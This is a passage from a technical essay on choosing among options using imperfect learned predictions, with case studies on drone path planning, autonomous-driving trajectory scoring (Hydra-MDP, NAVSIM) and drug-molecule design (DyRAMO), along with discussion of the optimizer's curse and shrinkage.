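These figures leave out problems for which the planner found no path. Higher targets need wider margins, which close some gaps between obstacles, so the planner finds a path less often. The comparison is still fair because the 55% covers the same problems. But with at most 100 test flights, a result of 100% is consistent with a true rate of about 97%.

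The guarantee assumes that new problems come from the same distribution as the practice problems. If the drone moves from still air to strong wind, the old errors may be smaller than the new ones. *Conformal Predictive Programming for Chance Constrained Optimization* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes a version that allows for such differences.

The guarantee also holds only on average across problems. If one mission in ten goes through a narrow canyon, a planner could fail every canyon mission and still meet a 90% guarantee. Zhao and colleagues propose calibrating separately for each type of problem.

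The guarantee also averages over possible sets of practice problems, so an unlucky set can give a margin that is too small. Zhao and colleagues give a stricter formula that limits this risk. It needs about 170 practice runs to give 95% confidence that the margin covers 90% of new cases, while the ordinary guarantee needs only nine.

A path may look best because the model underestimates its errors, which is the optimizer's curse again. *JEPA-Shield* states that its guarantee doesn't cover all the candidate paths at once. Natraj and colleagues define their error as the largest over every path that the model predicts would work, which solves the problem in theory. But they tried only ten paths per planning problem, so the planner could still choose a path with a larger error than any of those.

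### A limit or a penalty

A planner can also add a failure penalty to a path's cost and minimise the expected total. This is a weighted expected sum, with the penalty as the weight on risk.

Ono and colleagues tested this on 100 problems with a randomly placed obstacle. Their planner applied the penalty for every time step spent inside the obstacle.

| Penalty | Lowest probability of failure | Average | Highest |
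| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 37.5% | 100% |
| 100 | 0.9% | 3.1% | 12.2% |

With a penalty of 1, the planner always went straight through the obstacle. With a penalty of 10, it sometimes went around and sometimes went through, depending on how long the detour was. The same penalty can therefore produce very different risks, and an operator who wants a particular level of risk would have to find a new penalty for each map.

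Ono and Williams add that the size of the penalty is often arbitrary, since it is hard to compare the value of a scientific discovery with the loss of the vehicle. However, choosing a limit also makes this comparison indirectly. An operator who chooses a limit of 5% instead of 1% accepts more danger in return for better data, without saying how much better the data must be.

If the operator does know the cost of failure, a limit can lead to bad choices. Suppose the vehicle is worth $1 million and the limit is 1%. A planner that minimises fuel use would raise the risk from 0.1% to 0.9% to save $10 of fuel, although the expected loss rises by $8,000. It would also reject a path with a risk of 1.1%, however much fuel it saved. Ono and colleagues agree that a penalty is useful when the main concern is the cost of failure, and recommend a limit when the user wants a firm bound on its probability.

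When every path is dangerous, a planner with a penalty still chooses one, even if that path is almost certain to fail, whereas a planner with a limit may find no acceptable path. The operator must then decide whether to raise the limit or cancel the mission.

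## Choosing a driving trajectory: multiplying learned scores

A self-driving car has to judge the risk of each possible path from its sensor data. Many driving systems do this with a neural network trained to predict how well each candidate trajectory would meet each objective. *Hydra-MDP* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) described a planner of this kind that won a challenge on NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded drives. Researchers still use and extend the planner's design.

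Hydra-MDP chooses from a fixed list of 8,192 trajectories. To build the list, the researchers randomly sampled 700,000 four-second trajectories from a database of real drives, grouped them into clusters and kept the centre of each. In each scene, the network processes camera images and laser scans, and separate output heads score every trajectory for avoiding collisions, staying on the road, keeping a safe time gap, making progress and being comfortable. Another head scores how closely the trajectory resembles human driving.

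### Labels from simulation

A recorded drive shows only what one human did, which was nearly always safe, so it can't teach a network to recognize crashes. Li, Wang and colleagues therefore simulated all the candidate trajectories in every training scene. The simulator uses the true positions of the road and the other vehicles, and the heads learn to predict its results from sensor data alone.

*FlowR2A* (2026) describes the simulation. A controller steers a simple model of the car along the trajectory for four seconds, while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. *iPad* (2025) gives most of the rules for the labels:

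| Objective | Label | Role in the benchmark score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Avoiding collisions (a) | 0 for hitting a road user, 0.5 for a static object, otherwise 1 | Multiplied |
| Staying on the road (r) | 0 if any corner of the car leaves the drivable area, otherwise 1 | Multiplied |
| Safe time gap (g) | 0 if the car is ever less than a second from a collision at its current speed and heading, otherwise 1 | Averaged, weight 5 |
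| Progress (p) | 0 to 1, relative to a rule-based planner | Averaged, weight 5 |
| Comfort (c) | 0 if the motion exceeds set limits, such as a sideways acceleration of 4.89 m/s², otherwise 1 | Averaged, weight 2 |

The benchmark's score for one scene is:

a × r × (5g + 5p + 2c)/12

The first two objectives are hard conditions, so a car that leaves the road scores zero however much progress it makes. The other three can compensate for one another, so a car with an unsafe time gap but perfect progress and comfort still scores 7/12, or 0.58. *Adaptive-WAM* (2026) notes that the formula gives many different trajectories exactly the same score. For example, putting one wheel over the edge of the road and driving into a field both score zero.

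The benchmark averages all the scene scores and multiplies the result by 100. *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026) warns that multiplying the averages of the components gives a different answer. For one version of Hydra-MDP, multiplying the component averages gives 83.9, but the actual score is 86.5, because failures tend to occur in the same scenes.

### A sum of logarithms

Hydra-MDP picks the candidate with the highest value of:

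w₁ log h + w₂ log a + w₃ log r + w₄ log(5g + 5p + 2c)

Here h is the similarity to human driving, and the other letters now stand for predicted scores. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying, so this formula ranks the candidates in the same order as:

h^w₁ × a^w₂ × r^w₃ × (5g + 5p + 2c)^w₄

Each weight is therefore an exponent. If w₁ is 0 and the other weights are 1, this is the benchmark's formula applied to the predictions, apart from the constant 12. The product a × r is then the probability of meeting both hard conditions, if the conditions are independent given the scene and the predictions are true probabilities. With other exponents, the product is generally no longer that probability. An exponent of 0.5, for example, turns 0.01 into 0.1 and 0.81 into 0.9, so a predicted failure counts for less.

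Li, Wang and colleagues chose the weights by grid search, trying many combinations and keeping the best. They did this to compensate for heads that had learned their objectives imperfectly. The best weights were typically 0.01 to 0.1 for similarity to human driving, 0.1 to 1 for each hard condition, and 1 to 10 for the averaged part.

As in the airport study, a weight means little without the range it applies to, so these weights may not put comfort and progress above safety, even though they seem to. A predicted chance of avoiding a collision can easily run from 0.01 to 0.99, a range of 4.6 in the logarithm. Among reasonable trajectories, the averaged part might run only from 0.8 to 0.9, a range of 0.12 in the logarithm.

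Even so, some of these weights imply risky trade-offs. With w₂ = 0.5 and w₄ = 5, a 7% improvement in the averaged part offsets a drop from 0.99 to 0.50 in the predicted chance of avoiding a collision. That is sensible only if most of the head's predictions of 0.50 are false alarms.

### How one wrong prediction changes the choice

The logarithm is steep near zero and much flatter near one, so an error in a score has a larger effect when the score is near zero. The table assumes a weight of 1.

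| Correct value | Predicted value | Change in the logarithm | Change in the product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | −2.3 | 90% lower |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | −0.1 | 9% lower |
| 0.90 | 0.99 | +0.1 | 10% higher |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | −4.6 | 99% lower |

The error in the first row is large but rarely matters, because a trajectory with a 1% chance of avoiding a collision wouldn't be chosen anyway. The error in the last row rules out a good trajectory, and the other heads can't make up for it if their scores are already close to 1.

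Suppose the planner has two candidate trajectories that are both certain to stay on the road. The slow one has a 0.99 chance of avoiding a collision and a score of 0.85 on the averaged part, so its value is 0.842. The fast one has a 0.90 chance and a score of 0.90, so its value is 0.810, and the planner should choose the slow one.

If the collision head misclassifies a shadow as an obstacle and gives the slow trajectory 0.01, that trajectory's value drops to 0.009 and the fast one is chosen. The fast trajectory is also chosen if the head instead gives it 0.99, which raises its value to 0.891. Either error raises the risk of a collision from 1% to 10%. The second is harder to notice in the scores because it raises the logarithm of the fast trajectory's value by only 0.1.

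A long list of candidates partly protects against mistaken vetoes, because the planner can often choose a similar trajectory that the head hasn't scored too low. But it makes overconfidence more dangerous, since every extra candidate is another chance for the heads to score a bad trajectory too high.

Larger exponents make small errors in scores near 1 change the product much more. Kirby, Boulch and colleagues (2026) present DrivoR in *Driving on Registers*. This planner generates 64 candidate trajectories for each scene instead of using a fixed list. For a harder version of the benchmark, they raised the exponents to 10 for avoiding collisions, 13 for staying on the road and 6 for driving in the right direction. With an exponent of 10, predicting 0.90 instead of 0.99 for avoiding collisions lowers the product by 61%, compared with 9% for an exponent of 1.

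With these weights, DrivoR drove more safely and comfortably but made less progress. Kirby and colleagues tuned them on a validation set of only seven scenes, which overlaps with the test set. The benchmark's organisers approved this, but weights chosen on so few scenes may not work well on others.

### Separate heads and tuned weights

Li, Wang and colleagues compared several versions of the planner, all with the same list of 8,192 candidates:

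| Version | Benchmark score | Average for staying on the road |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Imitating human driving only | 80.9 | 89.1 |
| Adding one head for the overall score | 80.2 | 88.9 |
| Adding separate heads, without progress | 83.0 | 91.7 |
| The same heads with tuned weights | 85.7 | 96.1 |
| Adding a head for progress | 86.5 | 96.0 |

Predicting the overall score directly was worse than imitation alone. The researchers attribute this to the score's irregular distribution, since it drops to zero whenever a trajectory breaks a hard condition. Kirby and colleagues found the same pattern in DrivoR, which scored 90.0 with six separate heads and 88.2 with one on a validation set.

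Tuning the weights added 2.7 points, more than the gain from adding separate heads to imitation. If the heads predicted every label perfectly, the benchmark's formula would always pick the best candidate. The gain from tuning therefore comes from compensating for imperfect predictions, including the imitation score. The imitation scores of the 8,192 candidates add up to 100%, so their logarithms can vary widely and would easily dominate the sum without a small weight.

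*Hydra-MDP++* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for a camera-only successor. Tuning the weights raised the model's score from 85.0 to 86.5 and its average for staying on the road from 92.0 to 96.0.

### Why the heads miss good trajectories

Moving a trajectory by a few centimetres can change a label from 1 to 0. In *Designing Versatile Samples for Learned Trajectory Scoring*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that a good planner proposes few trajectories this close to failing, so the heads have few such examples to learn from. The researchers created more by moving the human driver's trajectory sideways towards the edge of the road, or forwards towards the vehicle ahead. They used the simulator to find the shifts that produced near misses and violations.

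They tested these examples on MeanFuser, a planner that proposes eight trajectories per scene. They left the planner unchanged and trained new heads to choose among its proposals, using the benchmark's formula to combine the heads' predictions without extra weights. With the new examples, the chosen trajectory broke a hard condition in 3.35% of scenes, down from 3.70%.

They also raised the planner's extended score from 90.1 to 90.4, while the same number of random examples raised it to 90.2. The extended score adds hard conditions for traffic lights and driving direction, and includes lane keeping and further measures of comfort in its average. Always picking the best of the eight proposals would have scored 94.3, so most of the possible improvement remained.

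The gap between the best candidate and the chosen one is larger when the list of candidates is long. *DriveTTO* (Rao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) examined a later version of Hydra-MDP with 16,384 candidates. The best candidate in each scene scored 99.9 on average under the original formula, but the ones the planner chose averaged 90.8.

Rao and colleagues also tested whether more candidates would help. They took the planner's 64 highest-rated candidates in each scene, added 960 new ones, and used DrivoR's scorer to choose among them. The best available score rose by 0.49 points, but the score of the chosen trajectories fell by 1.75, an example of the optimizer's curse.

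Adding a second scorer from a different planner reduced the problem. The researchers ranked candidates by the smaller of the two predicted improvements over the current choice, and the chosen trajectories scored 1.85 points higher than with one scorer. Both scorers now had to overrate a trajectory for it to be wrongly chosen, which is less likely if their errors aren't strongly correlated. However, using both scorers on only the original 64 candidates worked almost as well, so the extra candidates still added almost nothing.

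A scorer can also be accurate on familiar trajectories and fail on new ones. In *Test-Time Trajectory Optimization for Autonomous Driving*, Xu, Zablocki and colleagues (2026) used learned scorers to search for trajectories that weren't among a planner's proposals. With scorers trained on a fixed list of trajectories, the search produced worse results than the planner alone. With DrivoR's scorer, which had learned from newly generated trajectories, the search improved all seven planners they tested. They also kept the search close to the planner's proposals, where the scorer is more reliable.

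### Recent results

The table compares Hydra-MDP with some later planners on two tests. The standard test uses the original formula. The harder one uses the extended score on more difficult scenes and also scores how well the planner continues from situations close to where its first trajectory ended.

| Planner | How it chooses | Standard test | Harder test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hydra-MDP, later version | Scores 16,384 fixed candidates | 90.9 | 40.9 |
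| DrivoR | Generates and scores 64 candidates | 94.6 | 54.6 |
| DrivoR with Xu and colleagues' search | Searches near its own proposals | 94.7 | 56.3 |
| DriveTTO | Searches and checks changes with two scorers | 95.5 | 57.1 |
| TerraTransfer++ | Produces one trajectory | 95.5 | 59.4 |

*DriveSuprim* (2025) also chooses from a fixed list. It first narrows the list to a few hundred candidates, then compares those more carefully. It reached 93.5 on the standard test.

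In *TerraTransfer++* (2026), a teacher with access to the true state of the scene picks the best of 16 trajectories during training. The planner learns to produce that choice directly, so it doesn't score candidates while driving. This avoids the risk of a faulty scorer choosing a bad trajectory on the road, although the planner's single trajectory can still be wrong. This approach is also simpler than the search in DriveTTO, which takes a median of 1.31 seconds per scene.

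The best planners now score higher than human drivers, who score 94.8 on the standard test, but they don't necessarily drive more safely. The human drives have perfect averages for avoiding collisions and staying on the road, while DriveTTO scores zero in 1.13% of scenes. DriveTTO's total is higher mainly because its average for progress is 92.9, compared with 87.5 for humans. This difference adds about 2.3 points to its total, while the zeros subtract about 1.1.

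Within one scene, progress can't make up for a crash. When scores are averaged over thousands of scenes, however, slightly faster driving in most of them can outweigh a crash in one. To prevent this, an operator could limit the share of scenes that score zero, as the underwater vehicle's operator did for collisions.

The comparison with humans has another weakness. *S2Planner* (2026) notes that the other traffic follows its recorded movements and doesn't react to the car. The recorded human drive already fits that traffic, but if a planner drives differently, the other cars won't brake or make room for it, as real drivers might.

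### A missing objective

Multiplying scores does not protect against a failure that no head predicts. Leaving out an objective has the same effect as including a head that always outputs 1.

Li, Li and colleagues noticed that Hydra-MDP's original objectives didn't cover running red lights, drifting from the centre of the lane, or planning to go left one moment and right the next. They added heads for these problems and for driving direction. In a version with a large image network, the new heads raised their early form of the extended score from 83.4 to 84.1, but the average progress score fell from 85.7 to 84.0.

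In *Closing the Navigation Compliance Gap in End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, Wu, Steiner and colleagues (2025) gave Hydra-MDP every possible command at each intersection and found that it did not follow more than 30% of them. For example, it might turn left safely and smoothly when the command was to turn right.

They attribute this to the progress score, which gives partial credit to trajectories that leave the route, and to the training data, which includes only the command that the human driver followed in each scene. A planner can therefore do well by learning where people usually go at each intersection.

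Wu and colleagues built a dataset of 14,918 intersection scenes with every feasible command, for a total of 34,268 combinations of scene and command. They also added a head that predicts whether the trajectory will end on the commanded route. Their planner, NaviHydra, adds weighted logarithms of this and the other yes-or-no predictions. A grid search gave these weights:

| Prediction | Weight |
| --- | --- |
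| Safe time gap | 0.99 |
| Staying on the road | 0.90 |
| Avoiding collisions | 0.47 |
| Following the command | 0.25 |
| Progress | 0.08 |
| Comfort | 0.06 |
| Similarity to human driving | 0.01 |

With these weights, lowering the predicted chance of following the command from 0.99 to 0.01 reduces the combined score as much as lowering the chance of staying on the road from 0.99 to 0.28. The planner should therefore disobey a command when every way of following it looks dangerous, but not for a small gain in comfort.

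NaviHydra's rule also gives the time-gap score its own logarithm, so a low score alone can rule out a trajectory. Lowering that score from 0.99 to 0.01 reduces the value by 99% under this rule, compared with about 45% under the benchmark's formula if progress is 0.8 and comfort is perfect.

With the new data, adding the new head raised the share of commands the planner followed at intersections from 64.8% to 87.6%. Wu and colleagues also multiplied command-following by the benchmark score, so a trajectory had to both follow the command and be safe to score well. The head raised this combined measure from 55.8 to 77.5.

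The standard test would hardly have revealed the problem, because it pairs each scene only with the command that the human driver followed. In that test, the trajectories ended on the route 97.8% of the time without the head and 98.0% with it.

Training on the new intersection data also lowered NaviHydra's benchmark score at these intersections, from 91.4 to 88.0. Wu and colleagues attribute the drop to the difficulty of turning. A planner that ignores a command to turn can get a higher safety score by avoiding a difficult manoeuvre.

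## Designing a drug molecule: selecting on several imperfect predictions

Hydra-MDP chooses from a fixed list of trajectories, but a program that designs drug molecules generates its own candidates. *In Search of Beautiful Molecules* (van den Broek, Patel and colleagues, 2025) reports that estimates of the number of possible drug-like molecules range from 10³³ to 10⁶⁰. Laboratories can test only a tiny fraction of these, so the program relies on predictors. A long search tends to find molecules that the predictors score too highly.

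Yoshizawa, Ishida and colleagues studied this problem in *A data-driven generative strategy to avoid reward hacking in multi-objective molecular design* (2025), using molecules that block EGFR, a protein that some cancer drugs target. They wanted each molecule to block EGFR strongly, resist breakdown in the body and pass through cell membranes. They trained a separate model to predict each property from a molecule's structure.

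### How the search goes wrong

The generator writes each molecule as a string of characters. A neural network trained on 224,153 known molecules suggests how to continue a string, and a search algorithm concentrates on the partial strings that have led to high rewards.

To calculate the reward, the program converts each prediction into a desirability v between 0 and 1, then combines the three values with weights w:

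reward = (v₁^w₁ × v₂^w₂ × v₃^w₃)^(1/(w₁ + w₂ + w₃))

This is a weighted geometric mean. With equal weights, it ranks molecules in the same order as the product of their desirabilities, so it favours balanced molecules, just as the product favoured the courier's more balanced road. The reward isn't a joint probability, because a desirability measures how good a predicted level is, not how likely the molecule is to reach it.

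When the search used only this reward, all three predictions improved, but the molecules became very different from those in the predictors' training data and looked nothing like known EGFR inhibitors. Researchers call this reward hacking: the reward rises without producing the result the designer wanted.

A predictor might learn that molecules with one or two copies of a chemical group are more active than those with none. If no training molecule has five copies, the data can't correct a prediction that five would be excellent. *Evaluating AI-Generated Molecules for Drug Discovery* (Liu and Liu, 2026) describes a similar weakness in a common score for how well a molecule fits a protein. A program can raise that score just by adding atoms.

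### A reliability level for each property

Yoshizawa and colleagues' method, DyRAMO, restricts the search to molecules that resemble the training data. It measures resemblance with Tanimoto similarity, which is the number of structural features that two molecules share divided by the number that appear in either. If one molecule has 40 features and another has 50, and they share 36, their similarity is 36/54, or 0.67.

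For each predictor, the program finds the training molecule most similar to the candidate. If for even one predictor their similarity is below a minimum, called the reliability level, the candidate's reward is zero.

Each predictor needs its own reliability level because the three models were trained on different data. A molecule may closely resemble one tested against EGFR but be unlike any whose membrane permeability has been measured. Defining a single reliable region from the pooled training data would hide this problem.

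It is hard to choose the levels in advance. If they are too high, there may be no molecules that satisfy all three, or the generator may fail to find them. If they are too low, the predictions may be wrong. DyRAMO therefore adjusts the levels together by repeating three steps:

1. Choose a reliability level for each property.
2. Run the generator with those levels.
3. Score the run by multiplying the geometric mean of the levels, each rescaled to between 0 and 1, by the average reward of the best 10% of molecules.

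For example, rescaled levels of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 have a geometric mean of 0.62. If the best molecules have an average reward of 0.6, the run scores 0.37.

With 80 possible levels for each property, there are 512,000 combinations. DyRAMO tests ten at random, then uses Bayesian optimisation to choose 30 more. This technique builds a statistical model of how the levels affect the score and uses it to pick the next combination.

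Users can also ask for more reliability in the predictions that matter most. Giving priority to EGFR activity raised the average reliability level for that prediction from about 0.53 to 0.63.

### What the experiments found

In the main experiment, DyRAMO selected levels of 0.66 for EGFR activity, 0.55 for metabolic stability and 0.43 for permeability. Its score reached about 0.38, while randomly chosen levels gave scores between 0 and 0.2. The paper's example molecules were predicted to block half of EGFR's activity at concentrations below 10 nanomolar, and they contained a ring structure typical of known EGFR inhibitors.

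Yoshizawa and colleagues then removed approved EGFR drugs from the predictors' training data, and DyRAMO still generated one of them, gefitinib. In another test, they removed 777 molecules that were similar across the three datasets, which reduced the overlap between the regions where the predictors were reliable. DyRAMO again generated known inhibitors that were missing from the training data.

These results show that the limits still allow useful molecules that weren't in the predictors' training data. But the generator was trained on a large public database of molecules, which may have included some of these drugs. Finding a few known inhibitors also doesn't show how many of the new molecules would work, and the only evidence for those is predictions.

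Liu and Liu say that a high predicted score is only a hypothesis and that researchers rarely test it in the laboratory. Exceptions include rentosertib, an AI-designed drug for fibrosis that has reached a Phase 2a clinical trial.

The method also worked less well with more objectives. In a version with 13 properties, including solubility and avoiding eight other proteins, most of the reliability levels were low. Each new predictor adds another region the molecule has to fall within.

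### The optimizer's curse

Predictions still contain errors within these limits, and choosing the molecule with the highest prediction tends to select one whose prediction is too high. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) reproduces their main examples.

Suppose several options are equally good, and each has an estimate that is right on average. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the option with the highest estimate is overrated by these amounts on average:

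| Number of options | Overestimate, in standard deviations of the error |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |

The curse applies even when some options are better than others. The winner, the option with the highest estimate, has an estimate at least as high as the truly best option's and a true value no higher than that option's. The winner's error, meaning its estimate minus its true value, is therefore at least as large as the best option's error. The best option's error averages zero, so the winner's error averages zero or more.

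The overestimate shrinks when the options are easier to tell apart. With three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, the overestimate is 0.54 standard deviations, and the agent picks the best option 73% of the time. When the values are three standard deviations apart, the overestimate is 0.07. These figures come from *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007). An error in their original simulation had given 0.22 instead of 0.54.

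The option with the highest estimate can still be a good choice even if that estimate is too high. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, stresses that the problem is the overly optimistic estimate. If all the options are equally uncertain and nothing else distinguishes them in advance, the one with the highest estimate is the best bet.

The same effect applies when DyRAMO chooses reliability levels. The program compares 40 runs partly by their predicted rewards, so the best run's score is probably too high.

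### Errors in a combined score

When a program adds several predictions, the size of the curse depends on how their errors are correlated. Suppose there are m predictors, each with an error standard deviation of σ, and the correlation between any two errors on the same molecule is ρ. The variance of the total error is the sum of all the variances and covariances. There are m variances of σ² and m(m − 1) covariances of ρσ², so the total is:

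mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ²(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here are the results for three predictors with σ = 0.1 and 1,000 equally good molecules. The last column is 3.24 times the standard deviation.

| Error correlation ρ | Variance of the total error | Standard deviation | Average overestimate of the winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.173 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.245 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.300 | 0.97 |

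With a correlation of 0.5, a winning molecule with a true total of 1.8 would therefore have a predicted total of about 2.6. The winner is more overrated because the same molecule is more likely to get three favourable errors, even though no individual predictor has become less accurate.

Correlation between errors across molecules has the opposite effect, because an error that all the molecules share doesn't change their ranking. An agent therefore needs to know whether an error affects several predictions for one molecule or one prediction for many molecules.

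The calculation also assumes that the predictors are equally accurate for every molecule. They are usually less accurate for unfamiliar ones, and the curse can then lead to worse choices. Suppose 1,000 familiar molecules each have a true total of 2.0, and 1,000 unfamiliar ones each have a true total of 1.7. If σ is 0.1 for familiar molecules and 0.2 for unfamiliar ones, and the errors are independent, the highest predicted total will average about 2.56 among the familiar molecules and 2.82 among the unfamiliar ones. The program will therefore usually choose an unfamiliar molecule, even though every familiar one is better.

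### Why calibrating each predictor isn't enough

Random noise isn't the only cause of an overrated winner. It can also happen when every predictor is perfectly calibrated and has unlimited data.

Suppose half of all molecules belong to group A and half to group B. Predictor 1 gives every molecule a 0.5 chance of meeting objective 1. Predictor 2 gives group A a 0.8 chance of meeting objective 2 and group B a 0.2 chance.

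| | Prediction for objective 1 | True probability | Prediction for objective 2 | True probability | Predicted sum | True sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group A | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Group B | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

Predictor 1 gives every molecule 0.5, which is calibrated because half of all molecules meet objective 1. Predictor 2 is also calibrated, and its predictions of 0.8 for group A and 0.2 for group B are exactly right. Adding the two predictions gives 1.3 for A and 0.7 for B, although the true sum is 1.0 for both. The sum would also rank a molecule from group A above one whose predicted and true sums are both 1.2. Multiplying the predictions gives 0.40 for A and 0.10 for B, although the true joint probability is 0.16 for both if the objectives are independent within each group.

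The predictions need to be cross-calibrated, the stricter standard that the courier's forecasts also had to meet. In symbols, if Yᵢ is 1 when a molecule meets objective i and 0 otherwise, the requirement is:

E[Yᵢ | p₁, …, pₘ] = pᵢ for every objective i

In the example, this would change predictor 1's output to 0.2 when predictor 2's output is 0.8, and to 0.8 when predictor 2's output is 0.2. Both sums would then be 1.0. With this kind of calibration, a weighted sum of the predictions equals the molecule's expected value given all of them. If the candidates are independent and come from the same source as the calibration data, the highest sum is no longer an overestimate on average.

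This takes a lot of data, because three predictors that can each give ten values produce 1,000 combinations to check. A program that needs only the total can instead apply the correction described for X's reactions to the whole score, using the true totals of tested molecules. In the example, this gives both groups 1.0. But the correction must be refitted whenever the weights change, and it can't separate good molecules from bad ones with the same predicted total.

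Either correction can fail if the search leads to molecules unlike those in the calibration data. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) show how a model that is accurate on average can fail where an agent uses it. ("Winner's curse" is another common name for this effect.) In a version of their example, a treatment's benefit rises steadily up to 99% of the maximum dose, then drops to zero. A straight line fitted to unlimited data on random doses has a typical error of only about 6% of the greatest benefit. But the line is highest at the maximum dose, where it predicts almost the greatest benefit and the true benefit is zero.

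They also simulated assigning refugees to 43 American locations, in a setup where no assignment could raise expected employment above that of a random one. They trained models on 33,000 simulated refugees, used them to assign another 1,000, and evaluated those assignments with the same models' predictions. The estimated gains were around 60%. Training new models on resampled data didn't reliably remove the bias, because the new models can make the same mistakes as the old ones.

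Bastani and colleagues examined 55 *Management Science* papers on data-driven decisions, and 53 used this kind of evaluation. But a policy can be useful even if its evaluation is flawed. *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* (Bansak, Paulson and colleagues, 2026) checked the benefits of refugee matching in the United States with methods that give weight to recorded outcomes. The estimated gains were similar in size under every method, and most were statistically significant.

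### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to move each estimate towards what the agent would have expected before seeing it. This is called shrinkage. If true values vary around a mean μ with standard deviation τ, and the estimate has an error standard deviation of s, the adjusted value is:

α × estimate + (1 − α) × μ, where α = τ²/(τ² + s²)

The larger the error, the smaller α is, and the closer the result is to the mean.

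Suppose true totals have a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25. A familiar molecule has a predicted total of 2.2, and an unfamiliar one has 2.4. As before, σ is 0.1 for the familiar molecule and 0.2 for the unfamiliar one. If the errors are independent, the adjusted totals are 1.97 and 1.81, so the familiar molecule now ranks higher. If the two totals had been equally uncertain, shrinkage would have lowered them without changing their order.

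Shrinking each prediction separately lowers the total too little when the predictions' errors are correlated. If ρ is 0.5, the familiar molecule's total should fall to 1.86. But if the three objectives vary independently and the program shrinks each prediction using only its own predictor's error, the total falls just to 1.97. The program needs to include the error correlation in its estimate of s.

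Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, tested shrinkage on 167 experiments that Meta had run twice. For each experiment, they adjusted the first result and compared it with the second. Uniform shrinkage reduced the average error by 12%, but it lowered the estimates for truly successful changes too much. A hybrid method that shrinks extreme results proportionally less reduced the error by 21%.

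If τ and s are both 1 and μ is 0, uniform shrinkage turns a result of 6 into 3, while the hybrid method turns it into 5.4. Shrinking large results less makes sense for randomised experiments, where a very large result is probably at least partly real, but it could be a mistake in molecular design, where an extreme prediction may mean that the search has found a flaw in the predictor.

Mudd and colleagues also simulated decisions in which a change had to do well on two measures, but they estimated its effect on only one. When the true effects on the two measures were strongly correlated, uniform shrinkage made the estimates much too low. Doing well on the second measure was evidence of a real effect on the first, but the method did not use that evidence.

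The best correction also depends on its purpose. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) distinguishes the error in the winner's estimate from regret, which is the value lost by not choosing the best option. If the winner is estimated at 10 but is worth 7, and the best option is worth 8, the estimate is 3 too high but the regret is only 1.

In their simulations, no method was best for every purpose. They recommend the uncorrected estimates for minimising regret, because regret depends only on which option the agent picks. They recommend cross-fitting for estimating the winner's value when the options are similar. Cross-fitting means choosing a winner with one half of the data and estimating its value with the other, then swapping the halves and averaging the results.

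These recommendations come from experiments that compared a limited number of options using direct measurements. Those experiments don't show that uncorrected estimates are best for a molecular search, where some predictions are much less reliable than others.

### Penalties for uncertainty

A program can also subtract a penalty for uncertainty from each molecule's score. *Trustworthy Inverse Molecular Design via Alignment with Molecular Dynamics* describes a method that trains several neural networks on the same task and measures how much their predictions disagree. The search then favours molecules for which the predictions are similar. This restricts the search more gradually than a similarity limit does, but networks trained on the same data can make the same wrong prediction.

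Another approach rewards the probability that a property meets its target. *Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning-Guided Diffusion Models for 3D De Novo Molecular Design* (2025) uses the predictor's uncertainty to calculate this probability. A probability also gives the generator more to learn from than an all-or-nothing reward, under which nearly all molecules can score zero early in training.

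Suppose a molecule's activity must be at least 7 on some scale. If errors are normally distributed, a molecule with a predicted activity of 7.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5 has an 84% chance of meeting this requirement. A molecule with a predicted activity of 8 and a standard deviation of 2 has only a 69% chance, so the molecule with the more certain prediction ranks higher.

But this kind of reward can also favour uncertainty. If both molecules had a prediction of 6.5, the less certain one would rank higher, with a chance of 40% rather than 16%. That may be right if a chemist is looking for a rare success, but the reward can then lead the search back to unfamiliar molecules, where the uncertainty estimates themselves may be wrong.

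### The cost of staying close to known data

Reliability limits also exclude good molecules. Suppose a generator could produce 1,000 molecules inside the limits, 20 of them excellent, and 10,000 outside, 50 of them excellent. The limits would exclude 50 of the 70 excellent molecules.

The limits may still be worthwhile if the laboratory can test only 100 molecules. Suppose the predictors rank ten of the 20 excellent molecules inside the limits among their top 100 there, but do no better than chance outside the limits. Testing the top 100 from inside would then find ten excellent molecules, while testing the top 100 from outside would find an average of 0.5.

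Similarity is also an imperfect guide to reliability. Chemists know of many "activity cliffs", where a small change in a molecule's structure greatly changes its activity. A candidate can therefore pass DyRAMO's similarity test even though its predicted activity is badly wrong. Yoshizawa and colleagues suggest excluding pairs of molecules that another model predicts will form activity cliffs, but they note that such models also make mistakes.

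*Molecular LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of molecular design with language models, still lists predictor exploitation as an open problem. Van den Broek and colleagues argue that experienced chemists should review the candidates, since most predictors aren't accurate enough for new kinds of molecules. A chemist can reject a structure that is unstable or too hard to make, even when no predictor covers those properties.

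Yoshizawa and colleagues also propose using physical simulations to check molecules with unreliable predictions, and adding new laboratory data to widen the range of molecules for which the predictors are reliable. In the example above, the laboratory could use 20 of its 100 tests on molecules outside the limits, in place of the 20 lowest-ranked molecules inside them. If the predictors rank molecules inside the limits better than chance, the laboratory would miss fewer than two excellent molecules on average by making this swap. The new results would help improve predictions for similar molecules in the next round.

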